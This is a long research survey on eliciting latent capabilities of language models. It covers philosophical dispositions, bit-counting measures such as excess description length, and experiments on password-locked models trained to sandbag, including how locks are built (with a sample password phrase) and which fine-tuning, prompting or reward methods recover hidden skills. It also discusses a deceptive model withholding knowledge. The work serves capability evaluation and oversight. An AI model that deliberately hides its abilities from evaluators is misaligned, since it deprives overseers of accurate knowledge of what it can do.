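A simple case shows how this can happen. Suppose p units each send a signal of +1 or −1, and the output is the sum of these signals after each is multiplied by its own weight. To raise the output by 1, it is enough to move every weight by 1/p in the direction of its signal. The total distance moved is

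√(p × 1/p²) = 1/√p

which is 0.1 for 100 units and 0.001 for a million. For any fixed δ, a wide enough random network of this idealised kind would therefore count as having any skill that such networks can learn. One could make δ smaller for larger networks, but Jang and colleagues don't give a rule for choosing it.

*Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) reports experiments on transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The researchers left the interior weights random and trained only the input and output layers, which convert symbols into numbers and back. The resulting models were accurate on seven tasks, including arithmetic and recall. The researchers conclude that some capabilities are available before training and need only a learned encoding of the inputs.

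It seems at least as natural to credit the skill to the trained layers, which had to pick useful computations out of many random ones. A library of every possible book would contain a perfect French dictionary, but finding it would take as much information as writing it. The distinction in *The Master Key Hypothesis* implies that the random network lacks the skill, because the skill takes training to produce. That seems right here, but the same rule would also imply that a model lacks facts it was trained to forget if they came back only after brief fine-tuning.

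### Tests that change what they test

Training a random network to find out whether it can translate would give it the ability to translate. Philosophers call a lack that disappears under test "finkish", and they use the same word for a disposition that disappears under test. *Finkish Dispositions* (Lewis, 1997) credits C. B. Martin with refuting simple views of dispositions, such as the view that a glass is fragile if it would break if struck. Martin imagined a device that makes a dead wire live as soon as a conductor touches it, so anyone who tests the wire gets a current, although the untouched wire is dead. In reverse, the device cuts off a live wire at the first touch, so the wire always seems dead.

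Fine-tuning can cause both kinds of error. If the demonstrations teach French to a model that knew none, the model is like the dead wire. Clumsy fine-tuning can also damage a skill the model had. When a model sandbags in response to a prompt, however, its weights stay the same and it still has the skill. This is closer to what some philosophers call masking, as when an antidote stops a poison from working.

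To repair the simple view, Lewis looks for a property that the glass already has. The glass is fragile if the property and a blow would together cause it to break, provided it kept the property for long enough after being struck. The property must also include everything that the glass contributes to the breaking. A glass that has only part of what is needed, and would gain the rest when struck, isn't fragile. By the same reasoning, a model that has French grammar but no vocabulary can't translate, even if it could after fine-tuning added the words. An evaluator would therefore need to know how much the training added, and can try to measure this in bits.

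Lewis also requires the property to be intrinsic. He describes Willie, a weakling and a pacifist who is dangerous to mess with only because he has a very big brother. The dangerous disposition belongs to the brother. Similarly, if a model can answer biology questions only by looking up the answers on the web, the capability belongs to the model and the browser together.

A sandbagging model is a harder case because the interference comes from inside it. Kittle (2015) discusses Randolph Clarke's example of a strong man who acquires a property that saps his strength whenever he touches a heavy object. Some philosophers think a lasting internal obstacle like this means he lacks the ability to lift it, but Lewis allows that a thing may have two opposite dispositions at once. An auditor doesn't have to settle that dispute, but she does need to know who could remove the obstacle, because a model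 that never translates for a customer may translate for someone who can fine-tune it.

### Saying which extractors count

The claim that a model can translate French is therefore incomplete until the speaker says which extractors she means and what score counts as success. She might mean any prompt of up to 200 words that contains no translations, or fine-tuning on up to 100 demonstrations for less than $1,000.

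Ordinary words for dispositions need the same treatment. Lewis points out that defining a poison as something that causes death if swallowed leaves out at least the condition "without its antidote". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his approach as first specifying the stimulus and the response, then analysing what it is to have the disposition. For a language model, the stimulus is applying an extractor from the stated class, and the response is a passing score.

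Defining a capability relative to a class of extractors doesn't make it depend on the observer. Once an auditor has fixed the weights, the task, the pass mark and the class of extractors, it is a fact whether any extractor in the class would succeed, even if nobody tries. This answers the objection that a model would gain capabilities whenever the auditor's budget rose, say from $1,000 to $1 million. The larger budget doesn't change the model and only lets her ask whether a different class of extractors would succeed. Toxicity is relative in a similar way, because a dose of chocolate that is harmless to a person can poison a dog, but it isn't subjective. Of Greenblatt and colleagues' terms, only "hidden" depends on a particular observer, because it concerns what she knows.

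Choosing the class of methods still takes judgement, and a bad choice makes the claim useless. If the class includes unlimited training, even a random network counts as able to translate French, and if it includes only one fixed prompt, a model that refuses that prompt counts as unable to. The sensible choice depends on who will have access to the model. A company that sells access through a chat window can reasonably consider only prompts its customers could write, but if it plans to publish the weights, it has to include fine-tuning.

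## Eliciting or teaching: counting what the extractor supplies

Stating which extractors count makes a claim about a capability precise, but it doesn't show how much of a success is due to the model. Philosophers of mind have argued over an extreme case of this problem, a waterfall that plays chess. Water reaches the top of the falls in one of a vast number of possible states, and physics turns each into a different state at the bottom. An observer could label each top state with a chess position and the bottom state it leads to with a good reply. John Searle and others used examples like this to argue that a computation has no meaning of its own, only the meaning an observer gives it.

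The computer scientist Scott Aaronson replies that using the waterfall to choose a chess move would take two programs, one to turn the position on the board into a state of the water and another to turn the water's final state into a move. Those programs would almost certainly have to solve the chess problem themselves. Aaronson conjectures that for any chess program that uses a waterfall, there is an equally good one that doesn't, with similar needs for time and memory. If he is right, the waterfall contributes nothing to the choice of move, because the translating programs do all the computation.

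An extractor translates a model's behaviour into answers. Applying it to a model that lacks the knowledge tests how much the extractor itself contributes to those answers.

Aaronson also draws on how computer scientists compare problems. They call problem A no harder than problem B if someone with a solver for B could solve A with a little extra work. If the extra work could include solving A from scratch, A would count as no harder than any other problem, and the comparison would be meaningless. So they restrict the extra work to a weaker kind of computation than the problems require. The same restriction suits extractors, because their success is most informative when they are too weak to do the task alone.

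Removing the model is difficult because a prompt does nothing until some model reads it, so the evaluator needs a replacement. Suppose her prompt contains a French–English dictionary. A network with random weights would fail with that prompt because it can't read, and she might wrongly conclude that the original model supplied the French. She needs a replacement that can read English and look things up but has never learned French, and for most subjects no such model is readily available.

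Smaller models from the same family are an imperfect substitute. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* describes fine-tuning three sizes of the model Qwen2.5 on 29 worked solutions written by DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length. The version with 32 billion parameters (adjustable weights) recovered substantial reasoning performance, while those with 1.5 and 7 billion gained little or got worse, so the 29 solutions weren't enough by themselves. Having more room to store the solutions doesn't by itself explain the large model's gain, because it also improved substantially when the researchers trained only 0.03% as many parameters. But the large model might have been better at learning from examples, rather than already able to reason.

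Running an extractor with and without the model clearly shows where the knowledge came from when either the extractor or the model supplied all of it. Usually both contribute, so researchers have tried to measure, in bits, how much the extractor supplied.

### Excess description length

If a model assigns probability p to the correct answer, its loss on that answer is −log₂ p bits. The loss is 1 bit when p is 1/2, 2 bits when p is 1/4, 3 bits when p is 1/8, and zero when p is 1.

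*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* explains its measure with a story about Alice and Bob. They have identical copies of a model, the same training questions and the same training procedure, but only Alice has the answers. She wants Bob to end up with the same fine-tuned model as hers. Sending him the new weights could take billions of bits, so she sends the answers instead, one at a time, in a code based on the current model's predictions. An answer takes few bits to send if the model gives it a high probability. After each answer, both train their copies on that example, so the copies stay identical. The total length of Alice's message is the sum of the model's losses, each measured just before the model trains on that example.

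Some of those bits never become useful knowledge. If two translations of a word are equally good, no amount of training will predict which one Alice has, and the choice will go on costing a bit. The measure therefore subtracts what the finished model would still need for the same number of new examples:

excess description length = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example i before training on it, n is the number of examples, and L is the finished model's average loss on new examples.

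If a model's losses on four examples are 3, 1, 0.2 and 0.2 bits, and its final loss is 0.2 bits, the total loss is 4.4 bits. Of these, 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 bits remain unexplained, so the model absorbed 3.6 bits. After two examples, the probability it gave the right answer had risen from 1/8 to about 87%, which suggests that it could already do the task and the examples only had to show what the evaluator wanted.

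Suppose a model needs 100 examples, and its loss falls steadily from 2 bits, the loss from guessing among four options, to 0.5. The average loss is 1.25 bits, so the sum is about 125. Subtracting 100 × 0.5 = 50 leaves about 75 bits, which looks much more like teaching.

The total means little without the number of examples. The quick learner absorbed 0.9 bits per example and the slow one 0.75. But if the quick learner had gone on to 100 examples at 0.2 bits each, its total would still have been 3.6 bits, or 0.036 per example. The paper treats this steady fall in the amount absorbed per example as a sign of elicitation. When a model has to learn many separate things, that amount rises before it falls.

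The paper shows why with a simple model of a task made up of separate concepts. Suppose the task is to translate 100 French words, each example shows one of them at random, an unknown word costs 10 bits and a known word costs nothing. The expected figures are then:

| Examples | Bits Alice sends | Bits still needed for as many new examples | Excess description length | Per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
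| 10 | 95.6 | 90.4 | 5.2 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 634.0 | 366.0 | 267.9 | 2.7 |
| 180 | 836.2 | 294.9 | 541.3 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000.0 | 0.4 | 999.5 | 1.0 |

In the top row, the model has seen ten examples and learned nine or ten words, worth about 96 bits, but its excess description length is only 5 bits. Most new examples will involve words it hasn't seen, so its test loss has hardly changed. Excess description length counts only what helps with a new example drawn at random, so it can badly understate how much a model has learned when it is taught isolated facts. For such facts, it is simpler to test the model on ones the extractor never supplied.

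### Random answers, single examples and formats

Random answers are the extreme case of learning that doesn't carry over. If someone assigns the answers to 100 four-option questions at random, specifying them takes 2 bits each, or 200 in total. The trained model still has to guess on new questions, so it would need another 200 bits for 100 of those. The difference between the two totals is zero, even though the model may have memorised every answer in the first set. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) cites an estimate that models trained from scratch on random text store about 3.6 bits per parameter, and at that rate 56 parameters could hold the whole list.

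This matters if the exam questions leak into the training set. The evaluator should compute the final loss on new questions, in which case the measure is zero, even though the model now scores 100% on the exam. If she computes it on the leaked questions, the formula gives 200 − 0 = 200 bits, the length of the answer key.

The measure can be negative. A model that trains for too long on random answers may become confidently wrong about new questions, with a loss of 3 bits instead of 2, and the formula then gives 200 − 300 = −100. The paper's proof that the expected value is at least zero assumes that no training step makes the model worse, on average, at new examples.

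A single example can have a large effect when the model already has the right rule among several. Suppose it is equally likely to apply any of 1,024 rules, and some question has a different answer under each. Supplying that answer takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits and identifies the rule to use. Every later question that also has a different answer under each rule then takes 10 fewer bits. Elicitation can therefore require little information, because the example only has to identify a skill the model already has.

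A yes-or-no answer provides at most 1 bit on average, although a "yes" would provide 10 bits if only one of the 1,024 rules gave that answer. The mutual information between two quantities never exceeds the entropy of either, so the paper is mistaken when it suggests at one point that a label with little entropy, meaning one that is easy to guess, can still have high mutual information with the rule.

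A more practical problem is that the count can include bits for learning the reply format. Suppose the marking software accepts only replies of the form "The answer is X", and the model would normally write X alone. The loss on the first training example might be 20 bits for the wording and 1 bit for the answer. An evaluator who counts the whole reply will find that fine-tuning added about 20 bits, although the model learned nothing about the subject. A format can also make teaching look like elicitation, because the model learns the format within a few examples and the bits per example then fall, even if it has barely begun to learn the skill. The paper recommends counting the loss only on the answer, or teaching the format beforehand.

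Bob already has the questions, so the measure doesn't count them. If every question came with a dictionary, it would measure how much the model had to learn about translating with a dictionary, which is a different task from translating without one.

### What the experiments found

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* previews experiments on models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and TinyStories families. In the most convincing one, an intervention, the researchers first taught a model a skill such as multiplication, then measured how much information it needed for a target task that relied on the skill. That amount fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100, and the pattern of bits per example changed from that of teaching to that of elicitation. As with a model organism, the researchers knew that the skill was there, so it wasn't circular to call an improvement that took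 so little information "elicitation".

Shuffling the training labels as a check reduced the measure to nearly zero, as it should. *Bits That Count* applies the same measure to arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. Eliciting an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to comparable performance. In many cases, a few bits in a single example brought out a large fraction of a model's best performance.

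*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* limits how much of the model the extractor may change. The researchers trained only a randomly chosen set of parameters and compared the result with full fine-tuning. Training 10 to 100 parameters was enough to recover up to 50% of the performance gap between the pre-trained model and the fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% took thousands to tens of thousands. As the number of trained parameters increased, the share of the gap recovered fitted a logistic curve, rising slowly, then steeply, then levelling off.

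A parameter stored at 16-bit precision, which is common, can hold at most 16 bits, so 100 of them can hold at most 1,600. An estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter would lower the total to 360, but it comes from whole models and may not apply to a few scattered parameters. Either amount is tiny for a change that produces half the benefit of full fine-tuning. It would be hard to fit much of a subject into 1,600 bits, so most of what produced the improvement must already have been in the model. The parameter counts are also upper bounds, since a better choice of parameters might need fewer.

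In the preview, fine-tuning a small set of added weights did noticeably worse than full fine-tuning once the model absorbed more than a certain number of bits per trained parameter. This threshold was about 0.01 to 0.1 for elicitation and above 1 for teaching. The difference could help an evaluator tell elicitation from teaching, but the paper does not explain why the thresholds have these values.

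### The shortest program that does the task

Excess description length applies only to supervised fine-tuning. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose a measure that also covers prompts. They treat the extractor as a computer program that has access to the model's weights, and define the conditional complexity of a task as the length of the shortest such program that reaches a given score. With T for the task, δ for the score and θ for the weights,

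C(T, δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T, given θ.

Without the weights, the program has to do the whole task itself, and its minimum length is C(T, δ). The difference between the two lengths is the information that the model contains about the task. This difference puts a number on Aaronson's comparison, and it would be zero for a chess program that uses a waterfall.

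An extractor's length should be compared with both the length of the answer key and the length of the shortest program that computes the answers. Suppose a 20-bit prompt takes a model from guessing to a perfect score on 100 four-option questions. The answer key is 200 bits long, so the prompt can't contain it. Finding such a prompt by luck is also implausible, because there are only about two million strings of 20 bits or fewer, and random guesses have one chance in 2²⁰⁰ of all being right. But if the questions are multiplications, a short program can work out the answers without any model, so a short extractor would not by itself show that the model can multiply.

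The researchers measured real extractors by writing them as Python scripts. They counted the script and any data it needed, but not the standard software libraries. Some scripts contained a prompt, some contained training examples and fine-tuned the model on them, and others contained a small set of additional weights. The researchers compressed the prompts and examples using the model itself, so a French–English dictionary would add few bits for a model that could already predict the translations and many for one that couldn't. A definition of a "reasonable" prompt should treat the dictionary in roughly the same way.

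Vergara-Browne and colleagues wanted to test the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities during pre-training, the long first stage of training on general text, and that later training mostly teaches it what style and format to use with people. Zhou and colleagues had found that training on 1,000 examples could make a pre-trained model good at following instructions. Vergara-Browne and colleagues restate the hypothesis as the claim that many tasks that would otherwise need a long program need only a short one if it can use a pre-trained model.

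On the grade-school maths problems in GSM8K, the three pre-trained models tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the largest, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. Running a model without help already takes 2,952 bits of ordinary code, so the improvement required only about 1,400 more. Raising the score further, to 78.4%, took a program of about 1.2 million bits, the size of a single photograph in a standard image collection. English-to-French translation showed a similar pattern. A 3,992-bit program raised the smaller Olmo3-7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches a human one.

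The researchers repeated the measurements on the models before and after pre-training. The best score they could get from a randomly initialised Olmo3-7B on the maths problems was 1.1%, against 67.6% after pre-training. No extractor they tried could make up for the missing pre-training, even though some retrained the whole network. This is good evidence that the pre-trained model contributed most of the ability. A large enough program could still do better with the random weights. For example, one that contained a complete copy of the pre-trained model could ignore the random one and reach 67.6%, though it would be more than 100 billion bits long.

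The same consideration applies to the longest programs in the study. After pre-training, SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, needed a program of about 5 × 10¹⁰ bits to reach its best maths score. At 16 bits per parameter, that is about the size of SmolLM3. A program that long contains a replacement model, so its success is little evidence of what the original could do.

Post-training, the later stage that turns a pre-trained model into an assistant, greatly shortened the programs. Pre-trained Olmo3-7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best maths score, while the post-trained version gained little from programs longer than about 10,000 bits. Post-training also raised SmolLM3's best maths score from 58.4% to 82.8%. The researchers note that the developers had included these tests' training problems in post-training, which could account for part of the effect. In any case, post-training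 had put information into the weights that programs would otherwise have had to supply, so the developers had taught the model what later users could elicit.

### Disputes about superficial learning

Raghavendra and colleagues, and separately Nathan Lambert, had objected to the superficial alignment hypothesis. They argued that if a model already had a capability, a few examples should bring it to its best performance, but they found that performance often keeps improving with far more training. Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer that the number of bits needed depends on the target score. Their results fit this, since reaching 72.2% took few bits and the next six points took almost 300 times as many. The answer seems right to me, but it makes the hypothesis a weaker claim than it first seemed.

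Chen and colleagues tried to separate superficial from deeper knowledge by retraining only a model's output layer. This wasn't enough for good results on maths problems, so they concluded that fine-tuning for reasoning isn't superficial. But in the new measurements, retraining the output layer gave programs that were neither short nor accurate, while other methods did better with fewer bits. The failure of that one extractor therefore doesn't show that the model lacked the skill. Researchers have had a similar dispute over probes for years, and have also used description length there to judge how accessible information is.

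Nobody has found a principled number of bits at which elicitation ends and teaching begins, so any single cut-off would be arbitrary. Vergara-Browne and colleagues instead report the whole trade-off between length and score, though this is less convenient than a yes-or-no answer.

### How far to trust the numbers

Excess description length depends on the training procedure, the model and the data. Suppose the quick learner from the earlier example trains with smaller steps, so that its losses on the four examples are 3, 2.5, 2 and 1.5 bits. After many more passes over the same examples, it reaches the same final loss of 0.2 bits. The formula gives 9 − 0.8 = 8.2 bits instead of 3.6, although the starting model, the examples and the final performance are the same. An evaluator can use excess description length to compare two models only if she trains both with the same procedure, and even then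 the procedure may suit one model better than the other.

It also measures improvements in prediction, which can happen without improvements in performance. The small Qwen models that gained little or nothing in performance from the 29 worked solutions still got better at predicting held-out ones.

Task complexity doesn't depend on a particular training procedure, but nobody can compute it in general, because no method can find the shortest program for every task. Any program that researchers find gives only an upper bound, since a shorter one may exist.

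The length without the model is even harder to estimate, because that requires finding the shortest program that solves maths problems from scratch. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest that the difference between the two lengths could show how much publishing a model's weights would help someone with a dangerous task. That difference is the right quantity to measure, but they can't measure it yet.

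### Few bits can be hard to find

Neither measure includes the time spent searching. Suppose a model is locked with a random 40-bit password. A program that contains the password is only 40 bits longer than one that doesn't, so by the standard of task complexity the skill is very easy to elicit. But there are 2⁴⁰ possible passwords, and guessing blindly would take about 5.5 × 10¹¹ attempts on average, or around 17 years at 1,000 attempts a second. Another 20 bits would make the search about a million times longer.

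A longer extractor can be much easier to find. The 1,400 extra bits that helped Olmo3-32B with maths would be practically impossible to guess, but the researchers could write instructions or pick solved problems from a dataset because they knew what a useful prompt or example looks like. The search can still use a lot of information that the program's length doesn't include. For instance, the researchers trained on 395,000 examples to produce the small sets of additional weights for maths, but counted only the resulting weights.

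For some models, even blind search, which tries random changes to the weights, may be practical. Gan and Isola report in *Neural Thickets* that weight settings specialized for various tasks are common near the weights of large, well-trained models and extremely rare near those of small or poorly trained ones. If one random change in 1,000 produced a good specialist, it would take about 10 bits to specify that change and about 1,000 attempts to find it. Where specialists are very rare, a developer needs gradient descent, which uses the training examples to calculate which direction to move the weights.

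A few bits can also result from a lot of computation elsewhere. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a small model improved its answer to a problem by asking a stronger model ten yes-or-no questions. The ten replies recovered between 23% and 72% of the gap between the small and large models on standard benchmarks in maths, science and code. Ten bits can't spell out a long solution, so the small model must have contributed a good deal. But the stronger model had to understand the problem to give useful replies, and the small model shouldn't get credit for that understanding. Task complexity avoids this mistake because the program must work on every problem without outside help. At ten bits per problem, the stronger model would supply 10,000 bits over 1,000 problems.

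An evaluator therefore needs to record how many attempts the extractor made, how many examples it used, and whether it relied on another model, as well as how many bits it supplied. Fine-tuning might avoid the search for the 40-bit password, because each demonstration moves the weights a little towards the answers the evaluator wants, whereas a wrong password gives no hint about the right one.

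## Hidden on purpose: what fine-tuning recovers from password-locked models

An evaluator can check whether fine-tuning recovers a hidden skill without a search for the password only if she can measure that skill in some other way. Natural cases rarely allow this. If fine-tuning raises a model's score from 30% to 50%, its full ability might be 50% or 90%. Known natural cases are also scarce. Greenblatt and colleagues knew of only a few in 2024, and *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) still describes them as limited. They are probably a biased sample too, because people usually learn that a model had a hidden skill when some extraction method brings it out.

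The password lets researchers measure how much skill an extractor should recover. Suppose a locked model scores 20% without the password and 60% with it. An extractor that raises the score to 56% without using the password has recovered 36 of the 40 missing points, or 90% of the gap. The model certainly has enough skill to score 60%, but further training might add to that skill, so recovery can exceed 100%.

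*Password-locked models*, a 2023 forum post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposed using such models to test evaluators' methods. It predicted that fine-tuning on good answers would lift the lock very quickly, and that reward-based training would work only if the model came across good answers by itself. Greenblatt and colleagues then tested both predictions in about 4,000 training runs. This was the founding experiment on the question, though its main models had only about 7 billion parameters and are now old. Other researchers have since compared more extraction methods, tried to build locks that are harder to lift, and locked much larger models, including one with 70 billion parameters that Taylor and colleagues used.

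### Building a lock

Greenblatt and colleagues locked a capable model by training it on a strong model's answers when the prompt contained a password and on a weak model's answers otherwise. The password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", which they put before and after the problem. In four-fifths of the examples with weak answers, they put other text there, such as a remark about swordfish, so that the model had to learn the particular password and couldn't just respond to any odd addition.

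For programming problems, the strong model was Deepseek-7B-Coder, which the researchers fine-tuned on solutions by GPT-4. The weak model was the much smaller Pythia-1B, which they trained to imitate the strong one. Without that training, Pythia often made no meaningful attempt. They wanted poor attempts rather than nonsense, because an evaluator can usually get a model to at least try.

They used five tasks: programming, competition mathematics with written-out reasoning, code critiques (explaining the mistake in a faulty program), the multiple-choice exam MMLU, and a toy task that chains simple functions together. In the first four, they used separate problems for locking, extraction and testing, so an extractor couldn't succeed by reminding the model of test answers it had already seen.

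They also found that ordinary prompting didn't unlock the models. On the maths task, adding up to ten solved problems to the prompt didn't help, and neither did two simple jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's restrictions). Only prompts containing the password or something very close to it raised the score.

### What demonstrations recover

On the tasks with long answers, one demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and even 512 weren't much better than four. In the single-demonstration runs, Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked model on one problem and its solution, repeated 256, 512 or 1,024 times, and tested it on other problems. They chose the number of repetitions using the test scores, which inflates the results a little, but choosing among three settings is unlikely to explain such large gains.

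A single solved problem can't contain the skill of programming, so this was elicitation rather than teaching.

On MMLU, fine-tuning needed a few hundred demonstrations to recover the hidden skill. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a multiple-choice answer is less informative than a whole program and easier to memorise. A weak model may get a third of the questions right, so one correct letter hardly distinguishes a strong model from a weak one. A weak model is far less likely to write a long program that works. How much data an evaluator needs may therefore depend more on how informative each answer is than on how deeply the skill is hidden.

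The quality of the demonstrations mattered too. When they came from Llama-7B, a model of middling skill, the locked model became better than Llama-7B, probably because it couldn't fully copy Llama's mistakes. But the locked model often stayed far below its full ability, and adding more of these demonstrations didn't close the gap. This is a serious problem for tests of the most capable models, because the evaluator may have no demonstrator as good as the model. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, and they think their result weakens the conclusions of such tests.

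Fine-tuning on the reference critiques, which GPT-4 had written, never brought the locked model's code critiques up to the ceiling. The gap nearly disappeared when the researchers instead used critiques from the strong model that had supplied the good answers for the lock, but a real-world evaluator wouldn't have those. The ceiling may also be slightly misleading. The researchers had further trained the strong model with rewards for how closely a critique's meaning matched the reference, and they graded the test the same way, so some of the model's advantage may have been skill at satisfying that measure rather than at finding bugs.

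Training on a few of the *weak* model's answers also raised the locked model's score slightly on some tasks. These answers were examples of the poor behaviour that the lock was meant to produce, so they can't have taught the model to do better. Perhaps almost any further training disturbs a lock of this kind. The effect was much smaller than that of good demonstrations, and Greenblatt and colleagues think it explains only a small part of their main results.

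### Unlocking other subjects

An evaluator may have good demonstrations for only some of the skills she is worried about. To test whether that is enough, Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned locked models on 512 demonstrations from a single subject. In mathematics, training on algebra alone also unlocked geometry and number theory. On MMLU, results varied more between subjects but were usually about as good as those from training on all subjects. When one model was locked on both programming and maths, demonstrations of either skill helped restore the other.

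The researchers then gave each subject its own password. The model learned to answer biology questions well after the biology password and badly after the law password. Fine-tuning on demonstrations from one subject still unlocked the others, even though each password worked only for its own subject. The separate locks were less effective. The model scored higher without the right password and lower with it, so there was less performance to recover. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that the general difference between true and false answers is more salient to the model than the difference between true and false biology answers.

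The lock spread to a subject that the researchers had left out of the locking, even though nobody had trained the model to do badly there. Removing the lock on that subject took about as many demonstrations as removing an ordinary one. Greenblatt and colleagues describe training on a subject that was never locked as not very effective, which seems to mean that it gives the evaluator no shortcut.

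Unlocking may not spread in the same way in a model that withholds answers for reasons of its own, so it is risky to rely on it. *Password-locked models* warned that training on one task might lift a password lock on another without having that effect on a deceptive model. In these experiments, a single training run had put the same kind of lock on every topic. A deceptive model might answer honestly about algebra because it saw no reason to hide what it knew, but continue to withhold its knowledge of pathogens.

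### Rewards instead of demonstrations

Evaluators can use reward-based training when they can't write a good answer but can recognise one, for example by running a program against tests. Greenblatt and colleagues tried several methods, of which expert iteration is the easiest to follow. In each round, the locked model answered 640 problems without the password. The researchers marked each answer right or wrong, kept the best 64 and fine-tuned the model on them. The fine-tuned model then produced the answers for the next round. Over 50 rounds, they marked 32,000 answers.

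The locked model's starting accuracy matters a lot. If it is right 20% of the time, the first round contains about 128 correct answers, and all 64 that the researchers keep are correct. At 5%, there are about 32 correct answers, so half of the training examples are correct. That is ten times the original proportion, and the next round will probably start from a better model. At one in 1,000, a round has slightly less than an even chance of containing any correct answer, and a single correct answer would be mixed with 63 wrong ones in the training data. At one in a million, the chance of getting even one correct answer in all 50 rounds is about 3%.

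Expert iteration recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and code critiques when the weak model that the locked model imitated was good enough. So did a method that repeatedly compared pairs of the model's answers and trained it towards the better one. Recovery was worse in maths when the weak model was Pythia-1B, which is very bad at maths and almost never produced useful answers to train on.

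The extreme case was a model locked to produce random tokens, drawn from the same fixed distribution whatever the problem. Such output practically never contains a working program, so every answer scores zero and the reward doesn't distinguish between them. The researchers first tried making every token equally likely, but they tested models by taking the most likely token at each step. If the hidden skill made the right token even slightly more likely than the rest, the model would give the correct answer. The distribution they settled on avoided this problem because it already made some tokens more likely than others.

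When locked models answered with random tokens, reward-based training couldn't recover the skill, but demonstrations could, with only slightly more examples than other locks required. Reward-based training depends on the model producing good answers to reward. If none appear, the evaluator sees the same failures whether the skill is missing or hidden.

This dependence also has an advantage when the method succeeds. A mark of right or wrong carries at most one bit of information, so the evaluator is less likely to supply the answers by accident than when she writes demonstrations. But the marks add up over 32,000 answers, and a long enough run could teach the model something new.

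The forum post had already reported a small experiment in which the method failed. Its author trained Pythia models to add correctly when a sum had six or fewer single-digit numbers, but to leave out the later numbers in sums of seven to ten unless the prompt contained a password. Reward-based training hardly improved their scores on the longer sums without the password. In two of the four runs, it also worsened the model's performance with the password, so those runs are weaker evidence. The author thought that more training time and expertise might have solved this particular task.

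Greenblatt and colleagues ran into the problem of expertise themselves when they tried PPO, a standard reward-based method, and found it difficult to get working. Because they had the password, they knew the problem was with the method, not the model. An evaluator who got the same result with an ordinary model might have concluded that it lacked the skill.

A few mediocre demonstrations can help reward-based training get started. In one test, researchers fine-tuned a locked model on 16 answers from a model of intermediate strength before training it with rewards, and it often reached high scores in fewer steps than with rewards alone. They had to stop the fine-tuning earlier than the test scores suggested, perhaps because longer training taught the model to imitate the mediocre answers too closely. Using graded rewards instead of right-or-wrong ones also sped up training a little. In programming,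 though, another language model graded the code, and performance eventually fell because the highest-rated programs weren't always correct.

All these locked models imitated a weaker model, so they sometimes gave a good answer by accident. Jang and colleagues later trained models to withhold a skill. Reward-based training failed to extract it, but supervised training on correct examples quickly restored it.

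### Models locked from scratch

In the main experiments, the models had their skills before the researchers added the lock. Earlier work had found that fine-tuning often makes only superficial changes, which are easy to undo. A few demonstrations may therefore have just undone a superficial change made by a few thousand examples. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this possibility on models that had been locked throughout their training.

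They used the toy task for this, because training a full-sized language model from scratch would have cost too much. The models had 18 million parameters and learned 32 simple functions, each of which turns four digits into four others. For example, function 3 turns 1 6 1 8 into 0 9 0 7, and function 5 turns that into 0 0 7 9. The model had to apply the functions correctly when given the password, but otherwise treat 16 of the 32 as if they did nothing. If function 5 was one of these, the right answer without the password was to write 0 9 0 7 twice.

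Some of the models saw both kinds of answer from the start of training, so they were never without the lock. Unlocking them took two to four times as many demonstrations as unlocking models that had learned the skill first. Of the models that had learned the skill first, those trained on more locking data were harder to unlock. Every model still needed only a small number of demonstrations, which makes it less likely that the main results depend entirely on a thin lock. But the experiment used tiny models and a task with 32 rules, so it is weak evidence about a skill that a large model has learned to withhold over months of training.

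### The Elicitation Game

*The Elicitation Game* (2025), by Hofstätter and colleagues, compared prompting, steering and fine-tuning on two kinds of locked model. One had an ordinary password lock, except that without the password it gave wrong answers instead of imitating a weaker model. The other had the same lock plus circuit-breaking, further training that makes the model's activations, as well as its answers, differ when the password is missing. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* reports that prompting and fine-tuning could bring out the hidden skill on multiple-choice questions but steering could not, and that only fine-tuning worked on programming tasks. Hofstätter and colleagues therefore recommended fine-tuning.

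Later tests partly support that recommendation. *Reference-Grafting* built password locks into eleven models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103% of the gap on multiple-choice science questions. Adding random noise to the weights, which some researchers had proposed as a way to disrupt sandbagging, recovered at most 3%.

*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* gives a less favourable picture of fine-tuning. It tested extractors on locked versions of Mistral, a small open model, using the two designs from *The Elicitation Game*. One version of each lock was built on the "base" model, before post-training, and the other on the "instruct" model, which can follow instructions. The percentages of correct answers after extraction were:

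| Extractor | Password lock, base | Password lock, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the model's reply | 57 | 50 | 61 | 25 |
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 58 | 51 | 27 | 28 |
| Random noise in the weights | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 39 | 21 | 55 | 34 |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28 | 18 | 58 | 29 |

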